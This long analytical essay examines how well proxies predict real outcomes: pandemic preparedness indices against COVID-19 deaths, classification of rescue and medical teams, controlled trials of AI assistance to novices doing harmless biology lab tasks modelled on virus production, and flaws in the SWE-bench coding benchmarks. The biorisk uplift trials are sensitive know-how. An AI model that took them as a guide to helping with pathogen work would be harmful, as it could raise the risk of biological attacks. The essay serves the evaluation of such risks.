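The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. Their analysts used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The answers fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and how much people trust it. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2.

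The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review supported by WHO. A government rates its own capacities on 49 indicators in 19 areas, and outside experts check the ratings. Each indicator gets a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). WHO meant the evaluation to help a country find gaps and follow its progress under the International Health Regulations, which require states to detect and report outbreaks. Researchers have also averaged the scores to compare countries, though WHO did not intend the evaluation to rank them.

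Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.82 between the two ratings. Both ratings evidently measure similar things, mainly whether a country has laboratories, plans and laws. They are therefore more like a rescue team's portfolio of documents than its 36-hour exercise.

### Correlations that changed sign

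If the ratings work, countries with higher scores should have fewer deaths, so the validity coefficient should be negative. Haider and colleagues found positive correlations with COVID-19 deaths per million, 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. Their paper's title describes the ratings as "not correlated", but in these figures countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. After adjustment for the share of people aged 65 and over, neither rating predicted deaths.

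They also looked at how quickly countries found their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had confirmed cases brought from China. Countries with better index scores were slightly faster (a correlation of −0.32 with the number of days to detection), but the expected number of infected air passengers from China was a much better predictor (−0.61). The number of days is a poor measure of alertness because nobody knows when the first infected traveller landed in each country. The 26 also exclude any country that missed its early cases altogether, and only two of them were in the lowest of the index's three bands.

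The positive correlation with deaths did not last, at least in Europe. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, about 20 in all. These are his correlations between the index and reported COVID-19 deaths per head:

| Date | Correlation |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | none |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
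| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

With so few countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure, 0.52, is about 0.10 to 0.78. Even so, chance would not readily explain the change from 0.52 to −0.55. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares the early studies to judging castles that have faced only half-hearted attacks.

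*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared Joint External Evaluation scores in 96 countries with reported cases and deaths up to July 2021. Countries with better scores reported more infections, and the overall score had no clear relation to deaths. But the paper's summary table gives a maximum of 3,233,165 COVID-19 deaths per million people, which is impossible because it exceeds three deaths per person. At least one row must have the wrong label, so the paper's COVID-19 coefficients deserve little weight.

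Lee and colleagues also found that countries with better scores had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, had found a similar contrast in 91 countries. Each extra percentage point on the evaluation was associated with about 3 per cent fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, after adjustment for age, income, access to health care and other differences. For COVID-19, however, countries with better scores had more deaths after three months but no clear difference after six or twelve.

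Jain and colleagues suggest that the evaluation may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than pandemics of new ones. That is plausible, but their figures hardly test it, because most deaths from communicable diseases come from infections that are always present, such as tuberculosis and pneumonia. A country can keep those deaths down with clinics and vaccines and still be slow to notice a cholera outbreak.

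### Counting deaths, and whose deaths to expect

A country can report only the deaths it detects. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported deaths with modelled estimates of all COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021. High-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. Suppose the virus kills 100 people per 100,000 in a country that reports 75 per cent of deaths, and 200 per 100,000 in one that reports 9 per cent. The official rates would be 75 and 18 per 100,000, so the first country's death rate would appear about four times as high as the second's when it was actually half as high.

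Researchers can partly avoid this by using excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. They also have to allow for age, because COVID-19 killed mostly old people and highly rated countries tend to be rich and to have many of them. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did both with this ratio:

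ratio = excess deaths / Σ (*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the American death rate from COVID-19 in age group *i*, and *pᵢ* is the number of people of that age in the country. The sum is the number of deaths the country would have had at American rates. A country with 10,000 excess deaths and a sum of 5,000 has a ratio of 2. Across 183 countries, the index correlated 0.11 with the plain excess death rate and −0.39 with this ratio.

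The 2024 study separates the effects of counting and age. The table gives the factor by which a country's death rate 300 days after its first case changes when its score is 10 per cent higher and income is held constant. A factor above 1 means that better-rated countries had higher death rates.

| Death rate used | Index | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.09 | 1.06 |
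| Estimated total deaths | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.85 |

For the index, about half of the change comes from counting and half from age. Neither easily explains Goldschmidt's reversal, because he chose countries with fairly similar age structures and records, which can't have changed much in a year. The order in which the virus struck explains it better. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also lists epidemics that started earlier among the causes of the worldwide puzzle, along with misclassified deaths and older populations.

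The corrected results depend heavily on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute in Seattle. When they repeated the 2023 analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, a higher index score no longer predicted fewer deaths, and among the index's six categories only the risk environment still did. They point out that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which may well be a fault. But where records are poor, every total is a model's estimate, and a model that fills the gaps using features of a country related to its preparedness can create part of the correlation. According to the GHS Index website, the research team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

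### Politics and wealth

The United States scored highest in the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study had a lower age-adjusted ratio. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the US result to differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. Neither rating could measure what a government would decide in March 2020. Goldschmidt thinks a valid forward-looking score would have to forecast such decisions, and he calls the attempt "seemingly quixotic".

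The index includes a political item, government effectiveness, which correlated −0.60 with the age-adjusted ratio, compared with −0.39 for the whole index. Combining it with the items on laboratories, plans and agreements seems to have made the prediction worse.

The index may add nothing to what a country's wealth already predicts. In Goldschmidt's countries, excess mortality correlated −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with income per head. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relation was no longer statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index is mainly a marker of a country's general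 capacity.

Splitting the sample leaves fewer countries in each group, which makes any relation harder to detect. It also narrows the range of scores, but this explains little because, judging by the published figures, the spread within each group is at most about 13 per cent smaller than in the whole sample. The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues found lower age-adjusted death rates at higher scores in all four of its income groups, though none of the four results was statistically significant. The index may therefore help predict death rates beyond what income already predicts, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

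### What would count against a rating

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend both instruments in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* They argue that a total of deaths on one date combines several phases of a pandemic, hides differences between groups within a country, and ignores social and economic disruption. They add that comparing countries at one time is a weak way to find out what a policy or capacity achieved. Their main point is that a good response requires capacities, but also leaders who use them and a public that trusts those leaders. They say the instruments exist to find gaps that countries can fill, and that countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders.

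Much of this is right. The reversal in Europe alone shows that the first death counts could not refute the index. But Stoto and colleagues cite the 2023 result from Ledesma and colleagues as a sign that the index is "a good measure of resilience", without mentioning that the result disappeared with two other sets of estimates. If national death totals are too crude to be evidence against a rating, they can't be used to support it either.

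The defence also changes what the scores are for. Messick's view of validity allows this, since a score can help find gaps even if it doesn't predict deaths. But then the defence doesn't support ranking 195 countries or calling the top group "most prepared", a label most readers will surely take as a prediction.

The claim that a capacity is necessary can be tested. If it is true, countries without the capacity should nearly always do badly, while countries with it may do well or badly. The claim would be doubtful if accurate death counts showed that many countries that scored low on the capacity did well. An ordinary correlation is a poor test because it is also weakened by well-prepared countries that did badly, which the claim allows.

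Individual items can be tested against the tasks they describe. For example, a country with good surveillance should miss fewer of its deaths. In the 2024 study, a 10 per cent higher score on the index was associated with an 11 per cent higher share of deaths reported. Of the six categories, the risk environment had the strongest relation to that share. The item on real-time surveillance and reporting, which is about as close to this task as any, had no relation to it (a factor of 1.00). That should count against the surveillance item, even if the index is used only to find gaps.

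Researchers could also check the ratings against how fast countries expanded testing. Jain and colleagues note that the Joint External Evaluation covers laboratories and the availability of tests but not how fast a country can expand testing. In April 2020 the United States was approaching 4 million tests, while Nigeria, which has almost two-thirds as many people, had done about 7,000. If countries with high laboratory scores expanded testing no faster than similarly wealthy countries with lower scores, the evaluation would have missed the kind of gap it is meant to find.

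### Medical and rescue teams in the field

Teams should be easier to compare than countries, since many work in the same disaster. *Organizational structures, coordination, and financing mechanisms among governmental emergency medical teams* reports that nearly 300 foreign medical teams deployed after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, and that later evaluations found many responders poorly prepared. *Emergency medical teams in WHO's Western Pacific Region* mentions teams that arrived without basic equipment or medicines, and some that gave inappropriate care.

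The teams' records were poor too. The University of Manchester's *Developing Emergency Medical Team Deployments Worldwide* describes research on amputations after the earthquake, in which researchers compared the teams' statistics with a survey of 87 patients. Most teams had produced inadequate and unreliable data, with exceptions such as Médecins Sans Frontières and the Cuban teams, and patients' accounts of their care differed from the teams' reports. The university wrote this to show the influence of its own research, so it had some reason to stress how bad things were before, but the other accounts also describe a lack of data.

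WHO had no classification for medical teams in 2010, so we can't use Haiti to judge whether classified teams do better. Later missions provide some evidence. *Turning the World Health Organization Emergency Medical Team Experiences Into Actionable Standards* (Stewart, 2026) discusses a classified French field hospital that went to Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean, after a cyclone in December 2024. In 37 days, its staff of about 90 performed 268 procedures on 205 patients and returned the island's volume of surgery to its level before the cyclone.

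That is about seven procedures a day, the same as the number of major operations that WHO requires of a Type 2 team like this one. Some of the procedures were presumably minor, so the figure doesn't prove that the team met the standard, but a site visit can't provide this kind of figure. It also doesn't show whether an unclassified hospital with the same surgeons would have performed fewer. Practitioners interviewed for *Advancing emergency medical team classification in MENA region* believe that the standards make care safer, but they gave opinions, not data on patients' results.

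A search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, found no study that compared classified and unclassified medical teams in the same disaster, but a single search could easily miss one. *Consensus on key domains for emergency medical teams deployment evaluation* points out that countries may still accept unclassified teams, so the comparison should be possible.

Such a study would need careful records of patients, including how badly hurt they were on arrival and how they were some weeks later. Otherwise the results could be biased against the classified teams, as they were against the well-prepared countries. A team that keeps good records and follows up its patients will find more infections and failed operations than one that loses track of them, and so may look worse.

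The number of people a rescue team brings out alive, the obvious measure of its performance, depends partly on how soon it arrives. Suppose two equally skilled teams each search ten buildings. One arrives on the second day, when each building has a 10 per cent chance of yielding a survivor, and the other on the fifth, when the chance is 2 per cent. On average, the first team will make one live rescue and the second 0.2. If only the first team is classified, perhaps because it comes from a richer country with its own aircraft, classification will appear to make teams five times as good.

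A fair comparison of teams in Nepal in 2015, or in Türkiye and Syria in 2023, would therefore have to match worksites by type of building, hours since the collapse, and any signs of life before the team started. It would have to include the sites where nobody came out alive. It would also have to treat arrival time separately, because a certificate that helps a team get permission to land sooner may save lives even if the team is no better at rescue.

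Even good records from one earthquake might not be enough to show whether classified teams find more survivors than unclassified ones. If classified teams found survivors at 10 per cent of sites and unclassified teams at 5 per cent, researchers would need about 435 comparable sites per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could learn more per site from intermediate results, such as how long a team took to search a building or whether a later team found someone the first had missed.

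INSARAG, which can classify only a limited number of teams each year, could also draw lots to decide the order among equally ready teams. Researchers could then compare teams that had gone through the process with those still waiting. This would show whether classification improves teams, but not whether the exercise distinguishes good teams from bad ones.

### One pandemic

Exercises contain only the difficulties that their designers thought of and could afford to stage, so a real emergency can reveal important omissions, even ones nobody had thought to look for. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, countries competed with each other for diagnostic tests and protective equipment, and political leaders made decisions that preparedness plans had left to health agencies.

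COVID-19 was still only one emergency. The outcomes for the 183 countries in the 2023 study all come from the same virus in the same two years, when the countries were competing for the same vaccines. If the next virus mainly killed children, countries with low scores would suffer more deaths even if every country responded equally well, because they tend to have young populations. The unadjusted figures would then make the index look excellent. The relation between the index and excess mortality also changed during this pandemic. In the 59 countries that Jang and colleagues studied, it was weak or absent from 2022 to 2024.

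Smaller outbreaks are much more frequent than pandemics, so they would give researchers many separate events to study. For each outbreak of cholera or yellow fever, researchers could record the days from the first case to the first report, and from that report to the first control measures. If a rating predicted those delays among countries of similar wealth, over several diseases and years, that would support it better than any correlation with COVID-19 deaths could.

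## Controlled trials of AI assistance in the biology laboratory

Researchers could check preparedness ratings against what happened once a pandemic arrived. Nobody wants to wait for a biological attack to get similar evidence, so evaluators use harmless substitute tasks to assess whether an AI model would help an attacker. Some of these tasks are exam questions, and others take weeks in a laboratory.

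In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Because the choice is random, a difference too large for chance to explain is probably due to the AI. Such trials measure uplift directly and can be used to check cheaper tests. If models that beat experts on exam questions hardly help people in a laboratory, the exam scores are weak evidence of how much the models would help with an attack.

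### From exam questions to laboratory work

The proxies for biological risk form a rough ladder, on which each rung is closer to the mission and usually more expensive than the one before:

| Proxy | What a good result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers | The model has the knowledge | Whether a person can get at that knowledge and use it |
| Computer tasks, such as interpreting data | The model can apply the knowledge | Materials, equipment and manual skill |
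| A written plan marked by experts | A person with the model can describe the job | Whether the plan works and its author could carry it out |
| One laboratory task | A person with the model can do that task | The other tasks |
| A sequence of laboratory tasks | A person with the model can do most of the laboratory work | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and everything that follows |

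The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions on practical problems in virology. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets the mark only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 per cent.

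This scoring makes a moderate difference look large. Suppose every question has six statements and errors are independent. An expert who judges 78 per cent of the statements correctly will get about 23 per cent of the questions right, and a model that judges 87 per cent correctly will get about 43 per cent. The model is still better, but "twice the experts' score" exaggerates the difference in knowledge.

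Newer benchmarks are closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, which is often more ambiguous than the figures scientists choose for their papers. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The two best agents met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A benchmark whose questions point to the problem may therefore overstate how well a model would guide someone who doesn't know what to ask.

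In planning trials, participants write down how they would do the job and experts grade the plans. Chan and colleagues summarise two early ones. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain over the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI help. Neither result shows what would happen in a laboratory, where a convincing plan can fail and somebody who learns by trying may succeed with a rough one.

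### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public controlled trial of AI assistance in a physical biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous requests.

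The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used non-hazardous materials. They were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and measurement of RNA. The main outcome, chosen before the trial, was completing the middle three tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

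The assessors did not know which group a sample came from, and laboratory instruments provided most of the measurements, so the criterion was much more objective than supervisors' ratings of firefighters. The participants knew whether they had AI, which might have affected their effort.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

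People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture rates were 79.7 per cent with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence because people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned to a group, so those who stayed may have differed between the two groups.

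### What nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and outside experts and forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Only nine participants completed it, far fewer than planned. With so few completions, two more in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13, a success rate about 2.6 times as high, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with the same kind of test would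 have required roughly 250 people in each group.

The main result is compatible with AI having made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. It is good evidence against the large effect that the researchers had planned for, but it doesn't show that AI gave no uplift. A rescue team's single exercise has the same limitation, because one result is compatible with a wide range of success rates.

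Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines data with starting assumptions to estimate how probable different effect sizes are. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. This estimate is more informative than the main result because it uses every success in the trial. However, it is also easier to doubt, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and because the model lets results on one task influence the estimate for another.

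Hong and colleagues' model, which allowed for differences between tasks and participants, gave an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. Multiplying the gain across three tasks would imply that the whole sequence was 2.9 times as likely (1.42³), but this assumes equal gains and independent successes.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A few people who start well can therefore put their group ahead on a whole series, so chance could produce such a lopsided result much more easily than if the steps were independent. A model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

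This progress could have led to more completions if the trial had lasted another two months. Or AI may help mainly with getting started and leave people stuck at the same hard points. The AI group was behind at only one step, the final completion of molecular cloning. That fits the second, less worrying explanation, but one step is very little evidence.

### Larger gains on a computer

In the same month, February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect among novices working only on computers. Its 57 participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for those without AI and 22.2 per cent for experts who could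 use the internet but not AI.

Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures in each group. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so the risk ratio was about 3.5. The two measures differ more when success is common. In Active Site's cell culture task, the same results give a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.79. Zhang and colleagues' computer study still found a much larger effect than Active Site's, but comparing 4.16 with Active Site's 1.42 exaggerates the difference.

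Its design was also weaker. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the short-answer questions, alternating between having AI and not having it instead of being randomly assigned. Most were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no AI.

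The exception among the eight was a long virology design problem, on which people with AI scored 53.4 per cent and people without it 58.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and suspect that this removed much of the work AI could have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. If they are right about the paper, uplift on a written task depends heavily on what the comparison group gets, and a determined attacker may well find the key paper without AI.

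### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no experience in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI succeeded and one without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

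The figures for two attempts are unclear. The paper gives four successes out of five with AI and three out of five without it, but it describes only one extra success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without expert help.

The pilot is more useful for its lessons about design. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. But the task can also be too hard, as in Active Site's trial, where hardly anyone completed the core sequence even with AI. Researchers can't be sure that a task is feasible with AI before they run the trial.

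### Why the studies disagree

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these estimates directly, because the studies measured different things. On a question with a fixed answer, a participant can hand in what the model suggests, whereas participants in the laboratory also had to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while people with AI scored 25.3 per cent. Much of the uplift in that study may therefore reflect how often people accepted a good answer from the model.

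The users differed too. About half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, though few had handled laboratory equipment. Zhang and colleagues recruited people from fields such as English and philosophy for the short questions, and programmers for the coding tasks. Some already had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. All three studies described their participants as novices or something similar, but a biology student who has never grown cells needs different help from a philosopher skilled at questioning chatbots.

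Two things may explain why AI helped so little in the laboratory. The first is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask. The second is bad advice from the models. In the cloning task, people with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but they did not request the right materials any sooner, because the models' suggestions were often wrong.

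In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models' advice was frequently wrong. They conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also develops some of the benchmarks in use.

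If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date, because Rodriguez and colleagues show that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same problems. If manual skill was the main obstacle, better advice will help less. The trial offers some evidence against this second explanation, because many more people than expected succeeded at cell culture without AI, and that task was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. Both explanations could be partly right, and accurate advice is only a proxy for success in the laboratory until someone tests it there.

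### Objections to the laboratory trial

The most obvious objection is the age of the models. Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025 and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models. A short search found no completed laboratory trial with 2026 models, though a longer search might find one.

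Participants may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but they may not have used them more skilfully, and some may have used them more because they were stuck. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that poor elicitation is at least part of the explanation.

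Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI. However, they could examine this only for cell culture, and they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience in the relevant techniques.

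The ratio can also mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI triples a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and raises a trained biologist's from 10 to 15 per cent. The novice has the larger relative uplift, but the biologist's chance rises by 5 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.2. Which matters more depends on how many novices and how many trained biologists would attempt an attack, and a laboratory trial can't measure that.

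Active Site also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so participants did not have to obtain or set up anything. Because of these omissions, the trial's success rates overestimate how often someone starting from nothing would succeed. Whether the trial also overestimates uplift is unclear, because AI might help a great deal with the missing stages or not at all. Some of the trial's conditions were harsher than real life. Participants could not ask a friend for advice, study at home or continue after eight weeks, all of which an attacker might do.

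### A developer's trial without a laboratory

Laboratory trials take months, and developers release models more often than that. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection relied partly on a planning trial to assess Beam, a new model that anyone can download. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another downloadable model. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted indicators.

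Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and so did eight of the ten Kimi users. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56 and the other nine averaged 1.1. Reflection acknowledged the small sample and the outlier, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but could not measure uplift from either. The zeros are somewhat informative, since a person who scores zero with AI can't have gained any marks from it. The one high score is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows what that person would have written without Kimi. Even for Beam, where one person in ten scored above zero, the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

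Reflection clearly states the trial's main limit, which is that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial therefore did not cover manual skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The company calls the trial one piece of evidence and says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the firm conclusion about uplift. The trial better supports the narrower claim that Beam adds little to the risk from models already available, but only weakly, because it had ten people per model.

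Beam is also an example of how widely results can differ between proxies. It scored 52 per cent on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts. On questions about human pathogens, it had the highest score of the 13 models that Reflection compared. Yet nine of ten novices with an earlier version of Beam earned no marks for a plan. They may have asked poor questions, the model may have refused, or the marking may have been too strict to register partial knowledge. Reflection's published scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and each has very different implications for someone more skilled or more persistent.

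### Designing a better trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles and 33 guidelines for studies of this kind. The principles cover internal validity, statistical conclusion validity, construct validity, external validity and transparency. Internal validity is how confidently researchers can attribute a difference between groups to the AI rather than to something else. Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data are sufficient to support the claim.

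Active Site did well on several of these. It registered its main outcome and later its analysis plan, published its code, and blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people in that group reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but this is not worrying because they did it before learning who was in which group.

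The guidelines recommend fixing the version of a model for the whole trial, while Active Site added new models as they appeared. A fixed version makes the result easier to interpret, but a real attacker would switch to the better model. Researchers could fix the version and then run a smaller trial with each important new model, using the same tasks and kinds of participants. They would also learn whether success in the laboratory rises with benchmark scores, which is the criterion evidence that the benchmarks lack.

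Sample size is the most expensive requirement. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. With a two-sided test at that threshold, a trial would need about 540 people in each group, seven times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. A strict threshold reduces false alarms, but for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be worse. The guidelines' other advice, to estimate the size of an effect and report its uncertainty, seems more useful here. Researchers could decide in advance how large an uplift would matter and make the trial big enough to rule out an uplift of that size.

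Researchers can also get more information from each participant by dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest. At Active Site, nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so fewer participants provided data on the later task. Separate segments would fix this but would not show whether anyone can complete the whole sequence, so some participants should still attempt all of it.

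A third group could help settle whether participants fail because of bad advice or a lack of manual skill. This group would do the same harmless tasks using advice that experts had already checked. If its members failed as often as everyone else, manual skill would be the likely obstacle. If they did much better, the obstacle would be the models' accuracy or the participants' ability to question the models, both of which could improve quickly. Recruiting people with different amounts of training, and reporting their results separately as Chan and colleagues recommend, would answer part of the objection about skilled users.

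Even a very good trial would not show whether success in the laboratory leads to real attacks, and for that there is only expert judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Their forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw Active Site's results and one another's answers. They may have converged because they had better information or because they copied their peers, and only outbreaks could show whether the forecasts were right.

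## AI benchmark scores and real software and research work

Evaluators can check a coding test against real programming, whereas they can't check a biological test against real attacks. Programmers do this work every day, other people can inspect it, and letting an AI model try it is usually harmless.

The comparison matters for safety because a model that could do AI research by itself might speed up the development of more capable models, perhaps until they arrived faster than people could test them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called autonomous software engineering a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous capabilities. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which Kearns quotes, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools that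 include benchmarks. Using a coding score to judge whether a model could automate research requires extrapolating from test problems to real software, and then from software to research.

### How a coding test marks an answer

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Users report faults in these projects in public notes called issues, and somebody proposes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark uses issues that programmers had already fixed. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

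A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own patches, and some of the tests reject other correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that many flaws remained. In one problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a model can fix the bug and still fail for using another name. In another, the tests check all three bugs that the original patch fixed, but the model is told about only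 one.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. After auditing that one as well, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company withdrew its recommendation. The two audits chose problems differently, so the headline percentages need their denominators:

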